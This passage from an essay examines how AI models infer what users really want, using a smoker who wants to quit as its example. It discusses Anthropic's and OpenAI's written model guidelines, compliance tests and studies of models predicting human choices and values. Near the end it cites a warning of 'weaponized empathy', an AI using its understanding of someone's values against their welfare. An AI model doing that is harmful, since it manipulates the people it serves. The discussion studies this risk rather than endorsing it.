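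Suppose the smoker asks Claude to order twenty cigarettes. Her immediate desire is clear, and smoking is a decision about her own life. But her wish to stop may be a final goal, and the harm to her lungs affects her wellbeing. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgement to balance these considerations, and gives no formula. It tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and to avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It also admits that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question.

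Anthropic treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, whereas someone who has said she wants to improve her programming probably does. This standard is the user's own, but Claude has to predict what she would endorse, usually without seeing her reflect. Anthropic also lets Claude act on a reasonable inference that dependence isn't in her interest, and that inference needn't be based on what she would endorse.

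For wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than impose its own idea of what is good for that person. The smoker's neighbours use the same standard, the ordinary judgement of other people. According to Anthropic, people generally see flattery and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Most people would agree with that but disagree about whether to order the smoker's cigarettes, since ordering them could count as enabling an unhealthy pattern and refusing could count as paternalism.

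The smoker may also be using Claude through another business. Anthropic calls such businesses operators and lets them restrict what users can change about Claude's behaviour, though users keep some protections that operators can't remove. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. For example, a supermarket might tell its shopping assistant not to comment on customers' purchases. If the smoker then asked the assistant to question her whenever she ordered cigarettes, her wish about how it should interpret her orders would conflict with the supermarket's instruction, and the assistant might well follow the supermarket.

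### OpenAI's instructions for GPT

One aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company treats one of them, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. Under this value, OpenAI wants GPT, its name for the model, to understand what users, developers and OpenAI itself want and value, rather than obey people to the letter, and to use judgement where that understanding is incomplete.

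The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about how a model can go wrong when it works out what a person values. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails in cases nobody foresaw. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and can raise those considerations with her. For example, if she is about to send an angry email, GPT can suggest that she might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

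That rule would keep GPT from acting on a procedure like Ku's, which predicts what someone would value after reflecting and then serves those values. GPT can make the same prediction, but only to help the user think. The prediction is based on an observer's model of the user, while she makes the final decision by her own standard, or at least the one she holds at that moment.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example close to the smoker's case. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check with him once, then place the order if he confirms he wants to make an exception. When he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model should not question the order.

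If GPT treated cigarettes the same way, the smoker would get one question at midnight and then her cigarettes. By asking, GPT would respect her earlier request, but she asked it to stop her, and OpenAI has decided that one question is enough. Some people would be happy with that. Someone who meant "don't give in, whatever I say at midnight" would not, and would have to hope that a more explicit instruction worked. In the cupcake example, GPT also has to extend the earlier request to a case it didn't mention, much as Steiner and his reader discussed. Most people would extend it the same way, so it is easy to miss that GPT relies on their idea of what counts as an impulse.

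OpenAI asks for different kinds of evidence of what a user wants, depending on the subject. When GPT helps someone compare job offers, it can use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. But if a user who has said he is a convinced Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, GPT should give him the arguments on both sides, even if it expects him to prefer a partisan answer, unless he explicitly asks for one. Here OpenAI puts objectivity ahead of what might be the most accurate prediction of the user's taste.

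When GPT acts for someone, it also has to keep to the limits they agreed. In one of Clubic's examples, a user authorises a business trip with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to arrange it. GPT can't exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. This rule puts the user's stated terms above an observer's view of what is good for the user.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly. That is a fair worry, but somebody still has to make smaller decisions of the same kind, such as how many questions a smoker is asked before she gets her cigarettes.

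Mowshowitz thinks the new document is philosophically much like the old one. His main criticism is that in many of its new examples, several good reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The fondant example is better because the two things the user said conflict. It would be harder if the user confirmed the exception every night for a month. By then GPT would have good evidence that its one question wasn't working, and that the user wanted either the sweets or a stricter assistant.

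### Following the instructions

A model may not follow its written rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow earlier documents of this kind. It turned written rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts, collected responses from 16 models, and used language models to judge whether the responses complied. Compliance differed between companies by up to 20 per cent. The test also used each company's own model to judge whether that company's models had followed its rules. When the judge marks a response as non-compliant, either model may have misapplied the rule, or the rule's wording may allow both readings.

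OpenAI uses a similar method for the Model Spec, and found that its grading model judged more accurately when it was given a short note on what each prompt was testing along with the Spec. In theory, the Spec alone should have been enough. If a model can have trouble working out what OpenAI wants from a document written to explain it, it will probably also have trouble working out what a smoker wants from the things she buys.

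Neither test provides much evidence about how models work out what people value. A model could do well on a large set of prompts by refusing dangerous requests and telling the truth, but still handle the fondant case badly. The new Spec's rules on inferred wishes are only days old, and there seems to be no published test of them.

### Forecasting people and reading them

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, first posted in 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues compared two abilities of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3.

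The forecasting task used a collection of more than 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles. Suppose people can choose between 50 dollars for certain and a 60 per cent chance of 90 dollars. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 dollars on average, so someone who always maximised expected value would take it. Many people would take the 50 dollars instead. A forecaster who assumes rationality would predict that nearly everyone will gamble, and would be wrong about the people who choose the certain amount.

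The models made this kind of mistake both when they predicted people's choices and when they simulated them. Their answers were closer to the choices that maximize expected value than to the choices people had made. So in their forecasts they leaned towards the standard of ideal rationality, even though much human writing is about people making bad decisions.

In the other task, the models instead had to infer what a person liked from a choice that person had made. The task came from an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A child who picks a bag of only liquorice over a bag of chocolate, toffee and mints probably likes liquorice a lot, but one who picks a bag of liquorice, chocolate and toffee over a single mint may not care about the liquorice at all. Liu and colleagues found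 that the models' inferences correlated highly with the human participants' inferences.

These results fit together because people also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices. The models had apparently learned how people expect one another to choose, rather than how they actually choose. Armstrong would count this as a partial success. He thought that an AI wouldn't acquire the human empathy machine just by getting good at prediction, and these models had acquired some of it while still being poor at predicting people's choices between gambles. They had learned from text written by people who were using it all the time.

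These problems test only a small part of how people work out what someone values, though. Nobody choosing a bag of sweets had a craving to resist or had paid for a course on avoiding a particular sweet. People assume the choices are rational because nothing suggests a mistake, and they quickly drop that assumption when they hear that the smoker paid for a course on quitting. A model could match human judges on all 47 choices and still infer that the smoker simply likes smoking. It could also match their judgment of the smoker by repeating what people usually write about smokers.

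There is some evidence that language models have trouble with harder cases. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes 2024 work by Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The models could identify complex values such as human dignity when matching familiar patterns was enough, but they failed to identify the values at stake in ambiguous situations that required them to understand causes and intentions.

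All these models are now old. Nobody seems to have published a retest of Liu and colleagues' two tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it would be rash to say that today's models still expect people to be more rational than they are. Centaur's results suggest that training on records of real choices can greatly improve a model's forecasts of what people will choose. That training wouldn't necessarily improve the model's inferences about what people value. It might even make them less like human inferences, because human observers apparently assume that people choose more rationally than the records show.

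### What people click and what they say they want

The clearest measurement of a gap between an observer's standard and people's own comes from Smitha Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter's ranking algorithm, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). The algorithm chose posts partly by predicting what each user would like, share or reply to, so it used people's behavior to infer what they wanted.

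In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten or so tweets that Twitter's algorithm would show each of about 800 users, and the same number from a chronological feed of the accounts each user followed. They asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 per cent and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those tweets to the chronological ones.

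The gap between what users did and what they said they wanted was narrower than critics of social media might expect. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so their conduct was a reasonable guide to much of what they said they wanted. It was a poor guide mainly in politics, where people often respond to things they would rather not see. Similarly, a smoker's purchases may be an excellent guide to which bread she likes without showing whether she wants to smoke.

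Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because users wanted fewer tweets from the other political side. Someone who thinks citizens should hear opposing views will therefore object to the users' own standard too. A stated preference about one tweet is also only a quick answer to a researcher's question, and the researchers didn't ask users how Twitter should weigh those answers against their clicks.

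A company could train a chatbot on signals similar to those Twitter's algorithm used, such as how long people keep talking to it. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to be engaging in that way, and OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. Outsiders could check such claims by showing people the answers that keep them talking longest alongside the answers they say they want. No such audit of a widely used chatbot seems to be public.

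### Whose neighbours did the model learn from?

A model that learns to interpret people from human writing learns more from people who write a lot in languages that are common online. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) put questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's models. The answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the more recent models to answer as someone from a particular country or territory, the answers moved closer to those of people there for 71 to 81 per cent of the places tested.

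Other researchers doubt that surveys can measure a model's cultural alignment well. Li describes a 2025 paper in which Khan and colleagues found that three assumptions behind standard survey methods fail: that a model's answers stay stable when the format changes, that its answers to some questions predict its answers to others, and that instructions can reliably steer it towards a culture. They argue that apparent alignment sometimes results from the test's design. For example, a model whose answers resemble those of Swedes may resemble them less when the options appear in another order.

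Both papers are also about the values that a model expresses, which may differ from those it attributes to users. A person can hold liberal views and still recognise that her neighbour sincerely wants to pray. To test whether a model can do the same, researchers could describe to it the woman who prays every day and has paid for a course on leaving her church, and a woman who never prays and has paid for a course on joining one. If the model answers that the first really wants to leave and the second is only going through a phase, it is probably applying a secular standard to both. Researchers could repeat the test in Arabic, Hindi and Polish, and compare the model's answers with those of people who speak each language. The experiments on the true self provide most of the materials, but there seems to be no multilingual study of this kind on current models.

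The companies' written rules add cultural standards that don't come from the training text. Li cites a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues, who asked members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules they would want an AI to follow. Their rules differed from the developers' in some respects, and the differences reflected histories of oppression. People in such groups may have particular reasons to care how a machine describes them, and a developer who relies on humanity's accumulated wisdom has to decide whose wisdom to include.

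### Telling the model how to read you

OpenAI's updated Model Spec gives users some control over how GPT interprets them. Infobae reports that the company has dropped most of its detailed rules on style, because the right style depends on a user's language, culture and preferences, which GPT can infer from the user's comments and context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that GPT should draw on conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A smoker can therefore tell GPT, "Don't call me an addict, and don't take anything I say after an argument as final."

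If the smoker asks GPT not to think of her as an addict, it will almost certainly stop using the word. It is harder to know whether it will stop treating her as one when it recommends a holiday or estimates how likely she is to keep a promise to pay a bill. Steiner had this worry about language models. Telling a model which country to answer for is a cruder request of the same kind, and even that doesn't always work. No study seems to have tested whether telling a model how you want to be understood changes its later inferences on other subjects.

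A few researchers have begun to study whether people accept what a model infers about them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Bhada Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a humanlike chatbot for a month. In a two-hour interview afterwards, each person examined the AI's conclusions about their values, how it would make decisions based on them, and the evidence it gave. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Many said the experience helped them think about themselves, and some noticed that the AI's reasoning was persuading them.

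This may mean that the AI had read them correctly. But people will explain why they chose a face they had rejected, so they may also explain why they hold a value that a chatbot has assigned to them, particularly if it quotes their own messages as proof. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its understanding of someone's values against their welfare.

The researchers could run a stricter test by borrowing the card trick from the choice blindness experiments. They could give some participants a profile the model wrote about somebody else, or one with a few values reversed, and count how many object. If people accept the false profiles nearly as often as the true ones, their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If they reject most of the false ones, companies would have a good reason to show users what their models have inferred, as OpenAI wants GPT to do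 with job offers. No one seems to have published such an experiment on language models' profiles of their users, and neither company appears to have published how often users correct such inferences in ordinary use. A low correction rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because a smoker who never corrects her assistant may agree with its assumptions or may not have noticed them.
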